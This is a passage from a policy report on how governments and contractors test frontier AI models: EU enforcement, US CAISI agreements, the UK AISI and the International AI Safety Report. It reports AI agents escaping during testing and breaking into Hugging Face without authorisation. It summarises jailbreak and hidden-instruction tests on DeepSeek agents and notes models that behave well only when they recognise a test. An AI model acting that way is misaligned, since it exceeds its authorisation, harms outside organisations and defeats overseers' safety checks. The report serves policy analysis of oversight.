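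The whistleblower channel could matter because the office otherwise depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026).

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

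In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had judged the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission made a further request the following month, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

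These questions concern the same danger as the loss-of-control contract, but there is no documented link between the contractors' work and the requests. There is also no public record of the Commission evaluating a model under Article 92, restricting one or imposing a fine. Starting with questions is reasonable because the law allows the Commission to evaluate compliance only where the information it has already gathered is insufficient. If the companies' answers are poor, the Commission will have a stronger case for demanding access.

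The Commission may first have to settle whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. Legal experts disagree about this, according to Bot Mutiny. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and the OpenAI agents escaped while the company was testing them. If the Act does not cover models during testing, the Commission would gain its extensive rights of access only after some of the most dangerous experiments were over.

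Three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders in November to ask for full enforcement of the Act. They pointed out that its most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and called for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The contractors' private tests could help verify test results, since the AI Office could run them and compare the scores with the developer's. The tests would do little to verify how much computing power a developer had used, which requires records from its data centres.

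## Voluntary testing agreements between governments and AI companies

American and British officials have mostly had to rely on voluntary agreements, under which developers let them test models, usually before release. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that refuses to hand over a model. The developer knows the model better than any other partner could, and has the most to lose from a bad result. Officials run the tests, but the developer decides which models they can test and when.

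### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the testing centre inside the American standards agency NIST, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

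Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes some of what the companies provide but doesn't give the full terms. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings.

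Experts from other agencies take part through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group CAISI convenes. They help with questions that CAISI's own staff could not safely ask or grade. For example, if a model explains part of a nuclear weapon's design, only someone with a security clearance can tell whether the answer is correct and secret. Even the question might reveal what the government considers important.

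CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which is fast for a small body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The number of evaluations is a measure of effort, and outsiders cannot tell from it how thorough the tests were, how many models did badly or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

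### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. The best known, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were larger. CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common method of bypassing safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents had to read while doing a task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models.

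A gap between 94% and 8% is far too wide to be chance. It matters most to a business building a product on a DeepSeek model, because customers or hackers could easily misuse the product. The gap is less useful for judging what a skilled criminal could do, since DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and anyone with the expertise can remove the safeguards. OpenAI had also published the weights of one of the models in the comparison.

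The Commerce Department had a stake in the results, because the administration was promoting American AI exports and had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. There is no evidence that this affected the figures, and outsiders can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. But if a government mainly publishes bad results about a foreign rival, readers get a lopsided picture of the risks.

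CAISI could download DeepSeek's models, so it didn't need an agreement to test them. DeepSeek could not refuse, set a deadline or ask to see the report before publication. Publishing results is harder when a test depends on the developer's goodwill, but it has happened. In late 2024, CAISI and AISI published the results of joint tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had allowed before releasing the models.

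### Scale AI and the chemistry test

With so little money, CAISI needs outside help to build its tests. SecureBio, which assesses biological threats for the European Commission, also works for CAISI under contract. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies training data for AI models, instead signed a cooperative research and development agreement with CAISI, announced in February 2025. American law lets an agency contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but not money, so Scale has to benefit in other ways.

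Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Each question is "dual-use", meaning its answer could be used for good or harm. Earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests, which a model can easily recognise and refuse.

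Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, that score has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600), or 1.9 percentage points, so the best models' true rate is probably between 63% and 71%. This estimate is much more precise than one from a test of 40 tasks, but a gap of three or four points between two models could still be due to chance.

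Scale also found that models often recognised the danger in a question but answered it anyway. It had expected models to refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and a high risk, but found no such relationship. This result is more useful than the accuracy scores because a developer could act on it by training its models to weigh risk against benefit.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Only an uplift study could measure that, but DualChem could help CAISI choose which models to test in one.

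Scale's independence became harder to defend in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Meta's shares carry no votes, but Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI research. Meta develops frontier models, and it now owns almost half of a firm that helps the government write tests for them.

The conflict of interest could do harm in three ways. If Meta's staff learned the test questions, they could train a model on the answers. Scale might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about its largest shareholder's models. Other developers might refuse to let Scale test their unreleased models, for fear that Meta would learn about them. OpenAI and Google reportedly began ending their business with Scale soon after the deal.

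There is no evidence of any of this in DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Scale keeps the questions private, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favour one company's models. CAISI could reduce the problem by running the test itself and comparing Meta's results with those on a similar test that Scale did not write. If Meta's models did unusually well only on Scale's test, officials would have a reason to investigate.

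Scale also has a commercial interest unrelated to Meta. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" for any subject the government cares about. Helping for free is a good way to win later contracts, and Scale, like Gladstone, would probably sell more if officials were worried.

### The June executive order

CAISI's position was weak even before the summer of 2026. Its new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, left after four days and was reportedly pushed out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Lutnick had already made the centre the industry's main point of contact for testing, but in June 2026 the White House gave the most important decisions to another agency.

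Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

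1. Officials develop a classified set of tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model meets the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
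4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who might include the operators of power grids or banks. They get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging hacking abilities, because it knows how real attackers work and which systems they target. But the threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or manipulate millions of people would not meet it unless it was also good at hacking.

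The Congressional Research Service said the process could miss a dangerous model if a developer did not take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short. The order also provided no new money. The government would create an attractive target for spies by collecting details of powerful models and unpatched software flaws.

### The missing reports and the secret framework

About a week after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI did stop, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

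National security justifies withholding tasks, methods of attack and perhaps the threshold, but it is a weak reason to withhold every result. If a report showed that a model could break into a certain kind of network, criminals would know which model to use, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But AISI publishes models' scores on its cyber ranges without the solutions, which gives the public useful information at little risk.

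The White House finished its testing framework by the August deadline. An official confirmed this on 3 August but did not release the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The confirmation came only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

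By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It was concerned that officials could use a secret testing process for corrupt purposes or to manipulate AI models. There is no public evidence that they have, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the document. An official who can delay a company's product under unpublished criteria could reward a friendly developer or punish a critical one.

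The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, sent the refusal in a letter.

The framework is formally voluntary, but the administration has put strong pressure on developers. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official responded that the White House does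 not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story.

Both accounts could be partly true. A government can influence a release without formally approving it, especially when the developer wants federal contracts. Some of these interventions may well have prevented harm. But a developer cannot appeal against a rule it has never seen, and Congress cannot check whether officials treat all companies alike.

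### AISI's loss of access

In September, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

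Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It said that only a set of American organisations had access to the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Both companies had released new models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

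A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. It also made the same request for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. A government can reasonably want to check its own networks first. But Britain is a close ally, and sharing a model with a testing institute is very different from giving it to a foreign company or the public. The two governments could also have tested the models at the same time, as they did in 2024. The second reason explains why the United States was able to make the request but does not justify it.

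The delay may have harmed both countries. AISI had a larger budget than CAISI and years of experience with simulated networks. If AISI found a weakness that American testers had missed, the developer could fix it before release. Testing after release can still be informative, but by then millions of people may have the model.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. AISI's tests of OpenAI's two Astra models, published on 1 December, suggest that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating closely again.

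The restriction lasted only a few weeks, but it exposed a second weakness in AISI's position. AISI already needed the developers' consent to test their models, and it now appears to need the American government's as well. A phone call from Washington could end its access again. Many other countries have testing institutes with even less influence over American companies.

### The position in December

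By December the American system was a mixture of voluntary promises and informal control. Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and other companies met Trump on 29 September and agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". In October a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

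CAISI still had no permanent director in November, and the head of NIST was filling in. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

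More money would help, and OpenAI has also called for it. A company might support the body that tests it because it believes in testing, or because it prefers one federal tester to different rules in every state. But closeness to the president is a poor substitute for a legal mandate. The White House's reversal over AISI suggests that its testing policy can change quickly.

CAISI has continued to publish work on methods. On 24 November it requested comments by 22 February on a draft guide to uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Good public guidance could improve studies by AISI, the European contractors and universities. But if a government withholds its results, the public must trust that it applied its published methods well.

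### What the developer controls

Most basically, a developer controls whether officials see a model at all. Suppose developers are about to release ten models, two of which are dangerous, and the government's test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time. If developers submit all ten, the test will detect an average of 1.8 dangerous models. If one developer holds back a dangerous model, the average falls to 0.9, and even a perfect test would detect only one. Getting every developer to take part can therefore matter more than improving the test.

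Developers also choose which version to submit. A company could give evaluators a model in May and release a version with more training in June. If the later version is better at hacking, the first result will be out of date. Testers can guard against this by asking for the final version or by repeating the most important tests after release, which CAISI's agreements allow.

A review before release may also start too late. OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The executive order gives the government time to review a model before it goes to trusted partners, but it does not require a developer to involve the government before using the model on its own computers. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but only when developers let it.

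A thirty-day review period is long enough for only some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network, so a team could run twelve attempts in a row in less than three days. AISI's experiment on attachment to chatbots took four weeks of daily conversations, not counting the analysis. A large uplift study would also be difficult to recruit for, run and write up in a month. A fixed review period therefore favours automatic tests, even for dangers that depend on how people behave.

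Developers can also influence what assessors publish. An assessor might tone down a criticism to get the developer's permission to publish or, if it needs no permission, because the developer could refuse access next time. Governments are in a stronger position than non-profits such as METR, since developers have more reason to stay on good terms with governments. But once the administration told CAISI to stop publishing, it could not publish even where developers had no objection. A good agreement would settle in advance what the assessor may publish and when, limit the developer's objections to trade secrets and dangerous details, and protect the assessor from political interference.

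After a bad result, officials can tell the developer privately and hope that it fixes the problem. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one aim of the agreements. Telling the developer privately can work well when the problem is easy to fix, since the company avoids embarrassment and users get a safer product. It is much less reliable when the only remedy is to delay a release worth billions of dollars. Officials then have to persuade the company, apply informal pressure as they did with Anthropic, or accept the risk. No published rule ties any of these responses to a particular result.

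There is still a good case for voluntary agreements. They gave officials access to frontier models years before Congress was likely to pass a law, and CAISI's staff learned how to test the models by carrying out more than 40 evaluations. Companies may also share more information with a partner than with a regulator who could use it against them. CAISI's agreements can adapt to new models, whereas a law written around one kind of test could soon be out of date. These advantages are largest while testing is new and a bad result is unlikely to do much harm, and they shrink as the models become more dangerous.

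### Proposals for change

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could no longer pick the firm they expected to be most lenient.

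The assignment rule would help protect auditors that depend on one developer. A small firm that earns 60% of its income from one developer can hardly afford to lose that client. If the clearinghouse assigned the firm's work, an angry developer could not take the work elsewhere. But accreditation could become a barrier to new firms, and with only a few qualified auditors, the same ones would repeatedly meet the same developers. The biggest weakness is that payment is optional, so a developer that expected a bad result might stay out unless customers, insurers or a law required an audit.

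Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors under public oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. This argument is strong given what happened to CAISI during the year, but it also applies to the clearinghouse, which would be a federal body that a president might try to control. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to give federal agencies a meaningful role in overseeing the private auditors.

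Another proposal from the same think tank would keep the executive order's process but add an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or those run by MITRE, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

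This proposal is probably the easiest to carry out, because the centres already work for the agencies involved. It would protect the assessment from developers' influence better than from the government's. As with RAND and the Department of Homeland Security, a centre that depends on its sponsor has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The public would also learn little from a classified assessment, although Congress could ask the centre for a secret briefing.

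In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

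His plan deals with two of the largest gaps in the voluntary agreements, because developers could not refuse a test and officials would have legal power to act on a bad result. The waiting period would also cover models that companies use only internally. But officials would need to decide reliably which training is too risky, and no current test can establish that. A wrong decision could cost a company billions, so the law would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

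Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was shaping rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a smaller rival cannot. But the rules would apply to frontier developers, few of which are small, and would restrict Anthropic's most valuable work. The law's effect on competition would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold.

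Of the international agreements, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the widest support but the weakest terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits.

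| Proposal | Who would test | Could a developer refuse? | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors, assigned by a federal body | Yes | Developers choosing and paying their own auditors |
| Research centres in the executive order's process | Federally funded research centres | Yes | The NSA setting the standard and judging by it |
| Amodei's law | Outside testers, with evaluators inside companies | No | Refusals, and the lack of power after a bad result |
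| Paris Call | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Yes | Slow sharing of information about incidents |

The proposals could be combined. A law could require testing, a clearinghouse could assign most of the testers, and a government laboratory or research centre could handle the secret work. The shared warnings promised in Paris would help even if Congress never passed such a law.

Congress has considered some form of compulsory testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that outlines security tests for frontier models. Either could give CAISI or a successor a firmer basis. But compulsory testing would need far more staff than $10 million a year can pay for. If Congress required the tests without funding them, officials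 would have to rely on the developers' own results or on partners such as Scale that have other reasons to help.

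## The International AI Safety Report and the exercises built on it

Most governments have neither a testing institute nor an agreement with a developer, so they have to rely on published research. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the countries present agreed to support a shared survey of that research. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist from Montreal, to chair it, according to a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The team collects other people's findings and judges how far governments can rely on them, but doesn't test models itself.

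### Who controls the text

Bengio makes the final decisions on the report's scope, choice of writers and wording, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the project's rules. More than 30 people write the report under him. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate a member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but has no vote. AISI and Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat, which collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

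Britain therefore pays for a report it cannot change. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked the government for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence". Ministers still have some influence because they appoint the chair. They extended Bengio's term by 12 months for the 2026 edition, but could have chosen someone else.

DSIT hired Mila to recruit and pay the people who produced the 2026 edition, from technical writers to proofreaders. DSIT's official notice, *International Resource* (2025), records a direct award of £720,000 for a contract planned to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

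DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, and that only his own institute, Mila, could link them to him directly. Mila has the expertise, but a university could have employed the writers and still let Bengio direct their work. Hiring through Mila keeps the writers off the British government's payroll. But it also concentrates control, because Bengio, who picks the writers and settles the wording, founded the institute that pays them. DSIT prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, and publishing it would help readers judge how much this matters.

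Bengio also has ultimate responsibility for the report, though he and his colleagues warn in a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. That is reasonable for a survey, because the chair's job is to describe the field, not to give his own opinion. But if someone criticizes a particular sentence, there may be nobody who has to defend it.

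### From studies to conclusions

The rules let the writers use research that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. The writers are supposed to use "high-quality sources", but the rules do not define the term. People who review the medical literature often fix their search terms and criteria for including a study before they begin, so that others can repeat the search. Bengio's writers have more freedom, and readers have to trust their choices. The 2026 edition has 1,451 references in its 220 pages, far more than most officials could check.

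Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the government-nominated panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to non-profits and companies. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the 2026 edition. They can correct mistakes about their own models, but they have an interest in milder wording. The writers decide which comments to accept. It would be easier to judge the companies' influence if the writers published the comments with their replies.

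Assessing the evidence on a risk requires judging the quality of studies as well as counting them. Earlier studies of whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons found little or no effect, while a newer one by Anthropic found that AI gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble acquiring a weapon. The earlier studies are more numerous, but Bengio and colleagues point out that they had few participants, who may not have been typical, and tested models that were soon out of date. They conclude that the evidence is "mixed", which is fair. Anthropic was testing its own model, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards.

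When panel members disagree with the text, Bengio and the secretariat first look for a compromise. If they can't find one, Bengio decides, and the member can have the objection printed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes objections from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Printing objections is an easy way to show disagreement, though a named official may hesitate to contradict their own government in public.

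Many of the report's writers belong to the same small community as other outside assessors. Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead for the 2026 edition, works for SaferAI, which has contracts with both DSIT and the European Commission. Another chapter lead, Maksym Andriushchenko, sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. Because of this overlap, agreement between these bodies is less reassuring than it would be if they drew on separate groups of people.

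### How the wording on cyberattacks changed

The two full editions describe the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks quite differently.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use by attackers | Attackers "beginning to use" AI; state-sponsored groups exploring it | "Strong evidence" of active use by criminals and state-sponsored groups |
| Finding software flaws | Best model found 79% in one test, up from 21% for an earlier model | Best system found 77% in the final of a contest |
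| Real intrusions | No published system had carried one out by itself | One with 80–90% of the effort automated; none fully automated |
| Overall risk | "Growing but currently limited" | Effect on the number and severity of attacks uncertain |

The strongest new evidence on real attacks came from developers and security firms. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models for most of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. A month earlier, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), the first of several short updates between editions, had explained that new training techniques let models reason step by step and work alone for longer, which created new challenges in areas including cyber security.

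The figures for finding flaws can't be compared, despite appearing to show a slight decline, because they come from different tests based on the same American competition. According to the chapter in the 2026 edition, the system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, but the edition's summary gives this as a share of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". That share can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The error matters because ministers are more likely to read the summary than the chapter.

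The writers stopped calling the risk "limited" but did not call it large, because they had good evidence that attackers used AI but not that AI had caused more attacks. One source they quote reports that attacks on people's accounts and identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. If better tools had let defenders notice 66% of such attacks instead of 50%, the recorded number would have risen by 32% even if the true number had stayed the same.

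The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, which used evidence published before December 2025, stated that no AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish by itself. That statement was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without their developer's authorisation. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed every run on AISI's hardest simulated network.

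### The other findings

The International AI Safety Report divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The evidence is much better for some risks than for others.

| Risk | Best-supported finding in February 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abusive images | Many documented cases | How common and how severe the harm is |
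| Manipulation | In experiments, AI can change beliefs as well as human writers can | Whether it works on a large scale in ordinary life |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give detailed, expert-level instructions | How far the need for materials and practical skill still stops people |
| Loss of control | Existing systems lacked the necessary abilities | How quickly those abilities will develop |
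| Jobs | No effect on total employment; signs of fewer openings for early-career workers in fields such as writing | How many jobs AI will eventually replace |
| Human autonomy | Early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking | How much harm AI companions do, and to whom |

The row on manipulation is a useful check on AISI's persuasion experiments. AI generated only about 1% of the content that social media users saw flagged as misleading. Bengio and colleagues suggest that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, so cheaper writing may not help a propagandist much. But they report that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. AI may therefore influence many small decisions through writing that nobody would think to flag.

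The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which nobody has a clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face attack therefore does not contradict the report's finding, though it shows progress in the abilities the report warns about.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report is meant to help officials with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence until it may be too late. Evidence is slow to arrive partly because researchers can study many social effects only after people start using a model. If a study of a model's effect on jobs takes 18 months and the developer releases a new model every six months, three newer models will be out by the time the results appear. Developers also keep important information to themselves.

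Testing models before release gives quicker results, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": these results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at telling when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety check. The dilemma could therefore get worse as models improve, even if governments pay for more testing.

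Slowness is also the most obvious weakness of the report itself. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model just after the writers finished the first edition in December 2024, and Bengio had to add a note asking people to read every risk assessment with the new results in mind. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl accepted that one report a year was too slow and offered the short updates as a remedy. The updates help, but cover only a few subjects at a time. An official who consulted the 2026 edition in December 2026 would be relying on evidence at least a year old.

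Others may object to the report's scope. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition covered. It also drops the first edition's chapter on the gap between countries in AI research. India hosted the summit where Bengio's team was to present the new edition, and its technology minister used his foreword to call for fair access to computing power and data. Bengio replies that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, cover the rest. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but a small government with few AI experts would probably find one broad report easier to use than several narrow ones.

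The rules also forbid policy recommendations. Neutrality makes it easier for rival governments to take part, and China has nominated panel members for both editions. But neutrality can also lead to empty advice. On cyberattacks, for example, the International AI Safety Report advises policymakers to "strike a careful balance" between blocking attackers and helping defenders, which any minister could agree with without changing anything. The report is more helpful when it covers whether a measure works. It found limited evidence that teaching people about AI protects them from manipulation. An official planning a public education campaign can use that finding even though the report doesn't recommend for or against the campaign.

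### Three exercises with senior officials

RAND Europe, AISI and Mila ran table-top exercises based on the 2026 edition with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes these exercises. Its co-author Stephen Clare was also a lead writer of the 2026 edition.

In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet during a cyber crisis. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale attacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. If the ministers acted against the company, they would have to admit their own mistake and damage a national champion. They also had no reliable way to assess the model and had to depend on what the developer told them.

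In the second turn, a rival published the weights of a model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could run the new model on their own computers, so the ministers had much less leverage than in the first turn, when they could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis at all, when they could have been responding to it. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Afterwards, they named six priorities:

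- Agree in advance on what would turn an AI incident into a national crisis.
- Review how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-assisted attacks.
- Build independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks.
- Prepare specific, practical warnings for the organisations most at risk.
- Set up international arrangements that can start working quickly.
- Get regular information from developers, with public funding and contracts as leverage.

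An exercise like this could help officials discover gaps in their preparations, such as that nobody had decided when an incident becomes a crisis. It could not show how likely the crisis was or how much damage a real attack would cause, because the organisers decided that the crisis would happen and how well the criminals would do.

The call for independent capacity needs particular care because the organisers wrote a scenario in which the government could not assess the model by itself, which made the players likely to want that ability. AISI provides this kind of capacity and RAND Europe sells advice on AI risks, so two of the three organisers benefit when officials value such work. A fairer test would give some groups a trustworthy assessment of the model and see whether they made better decisions than the groups without one, though three sessions would have been too few for the organisers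 to learn much from the comparison.

Even so, the officials were probably right, since the European Commission later had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' attacks than the companies had volunteered. Unlike Britain, the three countries in the exercises can rely on the AI Office's power to demand access to a model, but they still need people who can explain the results to a cabinet within hours.

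### How governments have used the report

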